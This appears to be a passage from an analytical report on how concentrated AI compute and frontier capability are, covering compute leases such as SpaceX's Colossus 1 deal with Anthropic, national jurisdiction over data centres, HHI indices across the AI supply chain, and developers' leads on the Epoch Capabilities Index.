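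Musk has also claimed a faster way out of the deal, writing on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) points out that the companies' press release didn't mention this right. If the contract does contain it, its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as harm.

The shortage of frontier compute favours SpaceX in any dispute with Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC that the shortage would make it easy to find other customers for the chips, and it would also make it hard for Anthropic to find replacement chips. But SpaceX has a strong commercial reason not to cut Anthropic off, at least until it has another customer ready. A single customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

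Anthropic has other suppliers, but it can't freely leave them either. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. Even so, it may become more dependent on SpaceX. Musk said in November that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026). That would be more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1.

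### Dividing chips inside a company

A parent company that owns an AI laboratory has to divide its chips between that laboratory, its other products and the customers who rent from it. SpaceX told investors that it can use its compute for its own AI or sell access to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). By mid-2026 it had around 1.4 million H100e at its two Memphis sites. Renting out Colossus 1 left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips, or roughly 280,000 H100e, to Google from October for $920 million a month, and made a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI.

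The Google deal also shows how a tenant can protect itself. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google could cancel or take fewer chips at a lower price if SpaceX missed a September delivery date. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, was renting chips from SpaceX while renting out its own to Anthropic.

Google's internal choices could matter more than any of these leases. The assumptions behind Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind imply that, at the end of 2025, roughly 1.1 million H100e served Google's other cloud customers and 0.7 million ran its own non-DeepMind services, such as advertising. Google could in principle have moved that 0.7 million to DeepMind without breaking any customer contracts. DeepMind would then have had about 2.3 million H100e, well ahead of OpenAI, without any chips changing owner. The move would have cost Google advertising revenue,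 and some of the machines might have been poorly suited to the new work, so 0.7 million is roughly an upper limit rather than a forecast.

### What each party could do, and how fast

The last party with power over Colossus 1 is the US government. It can claim jurisdiction over the building, which is on American soil, and over the operator (SpaceX), the tenant (Anthropic) and the chip supplier (Nvidia), which are all American companies. The table gives a rough judgement of what each party could do at the site, counting from December 2026.

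| Party | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX as legal owner | Very little without breaking the lease | Look for a buyer, a lender or the next tenant | End the lease by notice and recover the chips |
| Investors or lenders, if there are any | Almost nothing | Declare a default if SpaceX misses payments | Take the chips and lease them to someone else |
| SpaceX as operator | Cut the power or network, probably in breach of contract | Give the machines to another user and face Anthropic in court | Refit the site with newer chips |
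| Anthropic as tenant | Switch chips between research and serving customers | Move some work to Amazon or Google, if they have room | Leave by notice, or start replacing the site with its own |
| SpaceX as SpaceXAI's parent | Reassign chips elsewhere that it hasn't rented out | Hold back new capacity for its own models | Decide who gets the next few hundred thousand chips |
| US government | Issue an order, if existing law allows it | Enforce the order or defend it in court | Pass a new law |

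The first column matters most for the risk of a sudden seizure of power. Anthropic chooses what the chips run, and SpaceX can switch them off. Legal title and notice periods have little effect over such a short time. For example, a right to evict a tenant with 90 days' notice would be a poor safeguard against damage the tenant could do in a week.

Slow changes make the right-hand column more important. A compute provider that can choose its customers every year or two has a lot of influence over which developers stay at the frontier, even if it never cuts off anyone's access.

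Each "party" is a group of people, sometimes a very small one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of stock. A company's share of compute doesn't show how many people inside it have to agree before it uses its chips for something new.

### Models that run on another company's cloud

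Colossus 1 is a fairly simple case because Anthropic rents the whole site and directs the work. Control is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform, and Amazon does it with several developers' models through its Bedrock service.

At Epoch AI's upper estimate, computing power equivalent to about 435,000 H100s was running OpenAI's models outside the company's direct control at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably can't, for instance, take Azure machines away from Microsoft's customers to run an experiment.

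Who pays for compute and who receives the revenue can help show whose compute it is, but the two leading developers have had different arrangements with their cloud partners. Before 2026 OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI's models and didn't pay for the compute. After a renegotiation in April 2026 it no longer receives a share. Anthropic pays for the compute when its cloud partners run Claude, counts all the revenue as its own and then pays the partners a share. Epoch AI therefore includes this compute in Anthropic's total but excludes the compute Azure uses to host OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total.

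Sales through cloud partners probably took only about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid these partners $360 million that year as their share of the revenue from those sales. Epoch AI thinks the partners' share was between 20% and 40%, which implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and it estimates roughly $1 billion. That is a little over a fifth of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, but the share of compute was probably lower because Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.

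These arrangements affect access to models as well as how compute is counted. A hospital or ministry that uses Claude through Amazon depends on both Anthropic and Amazon, and losing either could interrupt its service. However, a developer that sells through several clouds is harder for any one cloud company to cut off from its customers. Crediting all of this compute to the developer would hide both effects.

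### Whose laws apply?

Governments face a similar problem when they try to decide whether a data centre is under their control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty", 2025), divide the question into three levels:

- How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
- Which countries are the companies that own the data centres from?
- Which countries are the companies that supply the chips from?

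A data centre in France that Microsoft owns and fills with Nvidia chips is French by location but American by owner and chip supplier. If a French cloud company owned it instead, only the chip supplier would be American. Colossus 1 is American by all three measures.

The researchers applied these questions to nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. They counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips, and that 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. Most countries therefore had no AI compute from these providers. The study covers only compute that the public can rent, so it excludes compute that companies such as Meta keep for themselves.

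Hawkins and colleagues find that how sovereign a country is depends on whether one looks at where the data centres are, who operates them or who makes the chips. A government that fears losing supplies in a crisis may want data centres at home, and will have to accept the land, water and electricity they use. Domestic data centres offer less protection to a government that mainly fears pressure from Washington, because the operator and the chips may still be American.

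*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the second level more closely. Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. An American company running a data centre in another country could therefore have to answer to both governments. Both the United States and China have laws that can require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

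A search across 193 countries found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value, because they tended to run the biggest ones. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies' share by value was 56%. Chinese companies' share of all projects by value was 5%, which is probably an underestimate because information about Chinese projects is scarce.

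The 48% could also be too low, because 36% of the total value had no identified operator. American companies accounted for three quarters of the value with a known operator. But the data end in 2024 and include projects that may never be built. Investment is also an imperfect proxy for compute, since an expensive data centre can contain few AI chips.

According to Bogaart and colleagues' figures, 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If American companies operate half of the remaining 18%, the United States could, by a rough calculation, claim jurisdiction over about 81% by territory or nationality. Its claim through chip suppliers would be wider still, since many of the other data centres use Nvidia chips.

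A legal claim is much weaker than control, however. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim the same data centre, and that the outcome depends on what each can enforce and whether the company cooperates. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that promise customers more control over where their data and models are. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, surveyed the offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that these offers can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A government considering such a service should ask who can install software updates, who holds the encryption keys and whether it would keep running if the foreign company withdrew.

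### When Microsoft cut off a military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft reviewed the report and found evidence for parts of it. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued to supply other services to Israel.

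Microsoft, a private company, withdrew computing services from part of a state's military without a government order, but only about seven weeks after the news report. It had promised not to look at its customers' content, so it worked from its own business records. Even an operator that can cut off a customer in minutes may not know that the customer is misusing its services.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A customer with some warning and another willing supplier may lose little when a provider cuts it off. Moving would be much harder for a frontier developer than for an agency with stored recordings, because the developer would need hundreds of thousands of connected chips. According to Epoch AI, the price of renting such chips rose by about 30% in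 the first months of 2026.

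## How concentrated is frontier AI on the standard indices?

Economists combine market shares into a single number to compare industries or follow one industry over time. On the usual formulas, AI scores from about 325, typical of a market with many competitors, to 7,400, which is close to a monopoly. Most of that range comes from different choices about whom to count and in what unit, and little of it comes from errors in the data.

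### Three formulas

The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few holders. For the largest k holders it is:

CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The five hyperscalers' 71% share of AI compute is a five-firm concentration ratio. It would be the same if each of them owned 14.2%, or if one owned 67% and the others 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) separates those cases by squaring each holder's percentage share before adding:

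HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share, so a single holder of everything scores 100², or 10,000. Five holders with 14.2% each contribute about 1,010 to the index, while one with 67% and four with 1% each contribute about 4,490, even though both groups hold 71% in total.

The effective number turns the index back into a number of holders:

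N = 10,000 ÷ HHI

An HHI of 2,500 gives an effective number of four, because four equal holders would have the same score.

Political scientists apply this formula to parties' shares of votes or seats and call the result the effective number of parties. It measures how evenly the shares are spread, but not which parties can outvote the others. A parliament whose three parties hold 45%, 45% and 10% of the seats has an effective number of 2.4, and one split 55%, 35% and 10% has an effective number of 2.3. In the first parliament any two parties can form a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others, while in the second the largest party can govern alone.

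Most datasets name the large holders and lump the rest together as "other". Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, keeps the "other" group in the total but doesn't square its share. This treats the group as countless tiny holders, which gives the lowest possible HHI. If the unnamed holders have R% between them and none has more than m%, the true HHI can exceed that minimum by at most R × m.

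### The same five developers, counted two ways

Epoch AI's median estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 cover five frontier developers. The table compares each developer's use with their combined 6.1 million H100e and with the roughly 16 million H100e operating worldwide.

| Developer | Share of the five's compute | Squared | Share of world compute | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
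| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 100% | about 2,220 | 38% | about 325 |

Counting only these five developers, the HHI is about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal developers. But any five companies have an HHI of at least 2,000, so most of that figure comes from listing only five. Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only American developers. If the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies owned were split equally among five developers, and those were added to the list, the HHI would fall to about 1,680. American merger authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, so adding five fairly small competitors would remove that label.

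Uncertainty about the data matters less. DeepMind's compute is the least certain of the five developers', but the index is about 2,220 at the bottom of DeepMind's interval and about 2,450 at the top, with the other developers at their medians.

Measured by their shares of world compute, the same five companies contribute only about 325 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If no user in the other 62% had a larger share than OpenAI's 10.9%, that group could add at most about 670 points, for a total just under 1,000. The effective number of users would then be between 10 and 31.

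With Epoch AI's alternative world totals of 12 million and 20 million H100e, the five would contribute about 580 and 210.

The right total to measure against depends on the concern. The narrow comparison is better for judging who could build the next frontier model, because most of the chips that recommend videos or serve small businesses are irrelevant to that question. The world total is needed to judge whether one developer could run more AI workers than everyone else combined.

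The score also depends on the unit of measurement, even with only two companies. Two equal companies score 5,000. OpenAI and Anthropic score about 5,180 measured by H100e and 5,120 measured by electrical power, using the 1.9 and 1.4 gigawatts reported for them. Measured by reported spending on cloud compute in 2025, they score about 5,830, because Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI.

None of these indices measures absolute size. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in two years, but if every competitor had grown at the same rate, the HHI would be unchanged. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory with a million H100e could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

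A low score can also rise quickly. In a deliberately naive illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. If their shares were equal, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 200 to 800 and then to 3,200. Epoch AI doubts that the rise from 40% to 80% could happen smoothly, since by then the two companies' growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could make chips.

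### Owners and chip suppliers

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that Google owns about 5 million H100e, Microsoft just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Their shares of the 20 million total are about 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11% and 5%. The squares of these percentages add up to about 1,240. If nobody else owned more than Oracle, the full index would be at most about 1,380, equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners.

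The 71% ratio and Google's 25% share are enough to narrow down the five companies' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The other four companies share 46%. If they were equal, with 11.5% each, the five would contribute about 1,150. The contribution would be highest, at about 1,690, if one of the four had 25%, since none is larger than Google, and another had the remaining 21%.

If the five kept the same relative sizes as their combined share rose from 63% to 71%, their contribution to the HHI rose by about 27%. However, Epoch AI's newsletter puts the later share at about two thirds, which would make their contribution roughly 1,080.

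Treating the five hyperscalers as one American holder raises their contribution to the HHI from 1,240 to about 5,000. Merging holders always raises the index, even when no chips change hands. Whether to merge them depends on whether anyone, such as the US government, could direct all five at once.

Chip supply scores much higher than either use or ownership. Akimitsu reports that one firm, almost certainly Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. That share adds about 7,400 to the score. The other suppliers hardly affect this score, because even a single rival with the remaining 14% would add only 196.

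But Nvidia can't have 86% of the world's AI compute measured in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provide almost 4 million of the 20 million total, so Nvidia has at most about 80% and contributes at most about 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Counting only chips sold to outside customers would leave out most TPUs and give Nvidia a higher share. That count is reasonable for a startup trying to buy chips, but it ignores Google's ability to do without Nvidia.

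The supply of new chips is also changing faster than the existing stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. The number of chips shipped grew by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from the newer chips being more powerful.

### From AI models back to minerals

Akimitsu's study calculates the HHI for many layers of the AI supply chain, from models back to the minerals in chips. The model layer is the least concentrated by Akimitsu's figures, although most of the debate about competition in AI concerns the companies in that layer.

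| Layer | Basis of the shares | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | 19% | 1,149 |
| Cloud services | Revenue, by company | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Market share, by company | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share, by company | 57% | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | Output, by country | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
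| Advanced packaging | Market share, by company | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium | Output, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Market share, by company | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor. Market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give the reported concentration score. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into a working chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

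The figures for models and cloud services are the least reliable in the table. The model figure of 1,149 comes from a single day of OpenRouter data, 20 July 2026, and has all the biases of that platform's data. The cloud figure uses revenue as a stand-in for capacity. It is fairly close to the 1,240 for ownership of AI chips, but the two figures describe different industries, and only the chip figure includes Meta.

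Akimitsu labels these figures as proxies, but their faults don't change the broad pattern. Even if two companies each served half of all users of frontier AI models, the model layer would score 5,000, still far below packaging and lithography.

Another problem is that the minerals are grouped by country and most other layers by company. Pooling a country's companies raises the HHI, which exaggerates the contrast between minerals and those layers. Akimitsu also counts the organisations that produced frontier models and gets an HHI of about 490 for 2025. Grouping the models by country instead gives a higher HHI, which rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

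The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, China produced 79 of the 164 models in the sample and the United States produced 68. Those counts put the 2025 HHI between 4,040 and 4,150. Much of the reported rise therefore depends on the small, incomplete 2026 sample. Models are still far more concentrated by country than by company, but less concentrated by country than cobalt refining or gallium.

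### When one supplier can stop production

A chokepoint is a step in production that one company or country controls and that others can't easily replace. Akimitsu argues that the danger is a loss of supply, not a higher price. For a small price change, the effect on a product's cost is:

% change in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × % change in input price

Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost. If its price doubled, the chip would cost about 0.1% more, which the buyer would barely notice. But if the gallium stopped arriving, the factory might be unable to make the chip.

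China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu expects such chokepoints to weaken over time if governments support new capacity, because they depend mostly on refineries rather than on the location of the ore. For example, China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite. The HHI for graphite rises from 1,833 for reserves to 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing.

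Refiners can recover gallium while processing aluminium ore, so it doesn't need its own mine. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan produced gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A new producer could be undercut too, so Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee a minimum price or a buyer.

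The HHI doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Two layers could both score 9,800 even if replacing the supplier in one required new equipment at an existing refinery and replacing the supplier in the other required a machine that only one company in the world can build. Assessing a chokepoint would also require estimating how long customers' stocks would last and how soon a substitute could arrive.

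Controlling a chokepoint also gives narrower power than owning a fleet of chips. ASML could refuse to sell machines to chip makers and so prevent them from expanding, but existing AI data centres would keep running, and ASML wouldn't gain an AI system of its own. The more immediate political risk is that a government with authority over such a supplier might use that authority to keep other countries from building up their compute.

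Competition authorities have little power over these layers. American authorities can block an American cloud company from buying a competitor, but they can't create a second ASML or order China to open its refineries. Akimitsu therefore sees export controls, subsidies and new sources of supply as the main tools.

### Why a network of deals scores so low

Cen and colleagues applied the HHI to a network of company relationships drawn from news articles and other public documents. A company's share is its fraction of all relationships, counted month by month. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, and the table shows their values on the usual 10,000-point scale.

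| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Effective number | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 3,677 | 200 | 51 | 0.84 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 120 | 83 | 0.78 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 250 | 40 | 0.83 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 540 | 18 | 0.88 |
| Data | 559 | 260 | 38 | 0.76 |
| Models | 1,204 | 360 | 28 | 0.87 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated part, but their score of 540 is far below the 7,400 for chip supply. The main reason is that Cen and colleagues count relationships rather than money, so a ten-billion-dollar chip order has the same weight as a small pilot project. They note that shares based on revenue would probably give a higher score.

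The method also appears to cap the HHI at a low level. Each relationship involves two companies and the shares have to add up to 100%, so each company presumably gets half the credit. If Nvidia were a party to every deal in the network, it would have a 50% share, and the network's HHI would be only a little above 2,500.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all companies have the same share to almost 1 when one company has everything. The network has a high Gini, and the top 10% of companies hold 80% of the relationships. The Gini is high partly because the dataset includes thousands of companies that appear in only a few deals. For example, ten equal companies have a Gini of 0 and an effective number of 10. If ninety more companies join with negligible shares, the Gini rises to about 0.9, but the effective number stays at 10.

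Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising since 2023 because the Gini, the top 10% share and the effective number have all gone up. But by their own definition, a higher effective number means less concentration. A few companies may be doing many more deals while the group of important companies also grows.

The network is more useful for finding dependencies than for measuring market shares. Cen and colleagues grouped the organisations into clusters that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. In compute, Nvidia had 165 such links and AMD, the next highest, had 48. TSMC ranked highest on another score, which places suppliers above the organisations they supply. The American armed forces and federal agencies ranked near the bottom because they are buyers that depend on many others.

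### Who does the largest training runs?

Concentration in training runs is more directly relevant to the danger of exclusive capability than concentration in cloud revenue. But counting models, the simplest measure, is a poor one because it gives a minor release as much weight as the world's strongest system.

BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a summary of Stanford's annual survey of AI, lists 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba and 7 from Anthropic. Analytics Drift, a news site, gives a total of 95 for the year. On these figures, those four companies alone would contribute about 750 to the HHI, well above Akimitsu's 490 for the same year.

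By country, BestHub lists 50 models for the United States and 31 for China, and the HHI is about 3,870. China leads in Akimitsu's larger sample, but the HHI is only a few per cent higher. The index measures how uneven the shares are, regardless of which country has the largest.

Weighting each model by the compute used to train it should better show which developers do the most compute-intensive training. Suppose one developer trains a single model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations and another trains nine with 10²⁵ each. By count, the second developer has 90% of the models and the HHI is 8,200. By training compute, the first has 82% and the HHI is about 7,000. Both scores indicate heavy concentration, but the leading developer is different in each case.

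Poleg's chart of estimated training compute by country attributes nearly all of it to the United States and China. If two countries held all the compute, the HHI would be at least 5,000, so the actual HHI by country must be close to that or higher. An HHI by company would be more useful for spotting a private concentration of power, but the necessary figures are missing for many of the leading models.

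AI companies are also disclosing less. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades disclosure, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Missing data could raise or lower the index, because Poleg leaves out models without a compute estimate. In the example above, leaving out the large model would give the second developer 100% of the known training compute and hide the actual leader.

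Epoch AI says in its count of large models that it fills some gaps by estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. This is sensible for a rough total, but it means the compute shares partly measure capability. A developer that found a much more efficient training method would seem to have used more compute than it did.

Counting only training runs above a fixed size has a different flaw. As compute gets cheaper, more developers pass the cutoff, so the group looks less concentrated even if the leader is increasing its lead. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that around 30 would have passed that threshold by the start of 2027.

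### Concentration is not market power

Economists are wary of treating any of these indices as a measure of market power, which is roughly a company's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable guide to market power. A company may have a large share because it makes a better product, and it can't exploit that share for long if competitors can enter easily. Steven Berry and colleagues likewise object to inferring market power directly from concentration and want economists to study each industry separately.

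Defining a market differently can even reverse the measured trend in concentration. Akimitsu cites research that found that US product markets became more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally between 1990 and 2014. Another study defined markets narrowly, as a competition authority would, and found that the typical HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

Akimitsu's defence is that producers can't avoid any layer of the AI supply chain. This is convincing for lithography, where chip makers have only one supplier for the most advanced machines. It is weaker for AI models, since many users can switch between them in minutes.

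Nvidia has an enormous share of chip sales, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Customers that large can bargain, and Google and Amazon also design their own chips. A small cloud company or a university has much less leverage, so Nvidia may have considerable power over some buyers and little over others, a difference the HHI doesn't capture.

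The indices can also understate power, because they measure each layer separately. The OECD notes that companies in the AI compute supply chain increasingly operate at several levels, own stakes in one another and form investment partnerships. Google designs chips, owns more AI compute than anyone else, trains frontier models and rents compute to Anthropic. It can favour its own laboratory when chips are scarce, and that power wouldn't show up in its share of any one layer.

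## How far ahead is the leading developer, and does the lead grow?

Market shares show how many companies hold a resource, but not how good the leader's AI is. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Analysts can describe Anthropic's lead as five points, as the time a rival would take to match the score, or as the extra compute a rival would need to match it immediately.

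### How the index combines different tests

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. Developers don't all report results on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI gets round both problems with item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The core of it is one equation:

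expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the test results alone, without using a model's release date or training compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

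Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The first two rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two come from applying the same equation to the November 2026 scores.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
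| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

On ARC-AGI, going from 140 to 150 adds 47 percentage points to the expected score, while going from 169 to 174 adds about half a point. Gaps in raw percentages are therefore hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Some of that fall could be because the tests are now easy for both countries' models.

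Epoch AI points out that ECI scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. *General capability*, an online essay, objects that the size of a point comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability.

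### From points to months

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, a five-point gain takes about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12). But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days.

On 23 April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, almost six points above Anthropic's best model. At 14 points a year that is a five-month lead, yet Anthropic's Fable 5 passed it less than seven weeks later. The 14 points are the record's average annual rise over two years. An individual developer's best score stays flat for months and then jumps, and when a rival sets a record, that developer's next model may be almost ready. A lead expressed in months is therefore better read as a measure of the gap's size than as a forecast of when it will close.

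The same data partly show whether leads grow. Among American developers, leads have mostly widened and then narrowed. OpenAI's lead over the next company grew from two points in December 2025 to nearly six in April, but by June Anthropic was ahead and Google was almost eight points behind. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, bringing the company the closest it had been to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*).

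Training compute is another way to measure the gap. Suppose that each year developers use four times as much of it and find methods that need only a third as much for the same result. The frontier then advances as if compute had grown twelvefold. If that yearly advance is 14 points, a five-point gap corresponds to a factor of 12^(5/14), or about 2.4. A rival with equally good methods would therefore need about 2.4 times as much training compute to close the gap now. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the measure is useful because two companies the same number of points behind may have very different prospects if only one can rent more chips.

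### Tests that run out, and skills that differ

Strong models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests used to compare them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Once a model reaches the maximum score, the test can't measure any further ability. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would have no ECI score until someone wrote harder tests.

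Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November. That three-point difference equals two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Such revisions mostly cancel out when two models' scores move together, but they matter when comparing a new model with an old trend line. Since November, Epoch AI has also calculated the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

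A bigger difficulty is that which developer leads depends on the skill being measured. Lee put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering, which is probably the more relevant skill for speeding up AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design and finance, but also found it weak at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own tasks. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are level on the index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to deal with this by giving each model four ability scores instead of one.

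The index also covers only models that outsiders can test or whose developers have published results. If a developer kept a much stronger model private, the index would not show its lead.

### The gap between the United States and China

Every model that has set an ECI record since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag over that period at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The table uses Epoch's scores up to August 2026 to give a more recent estimate, showing how long it took for any Chinese model to match selected American record-holders.

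| American model | ECI | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7 |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

The lag seems to shrink, but the table can include only models that a Chinese developer has already matched. GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March 2026 and was still unmatched almost six months later, when Epoch AI collected the data.

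Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 157.3, when the American record was 162.5. An American model had first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, a little over four months earlier. Across the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score, the lag ranges from just under three months to seven months.

The measurement date matters almost as much. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3's release, the same calculation gives a lag of seven months. This is partly why scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, finds that reasonable definitions of the gap give different answers.

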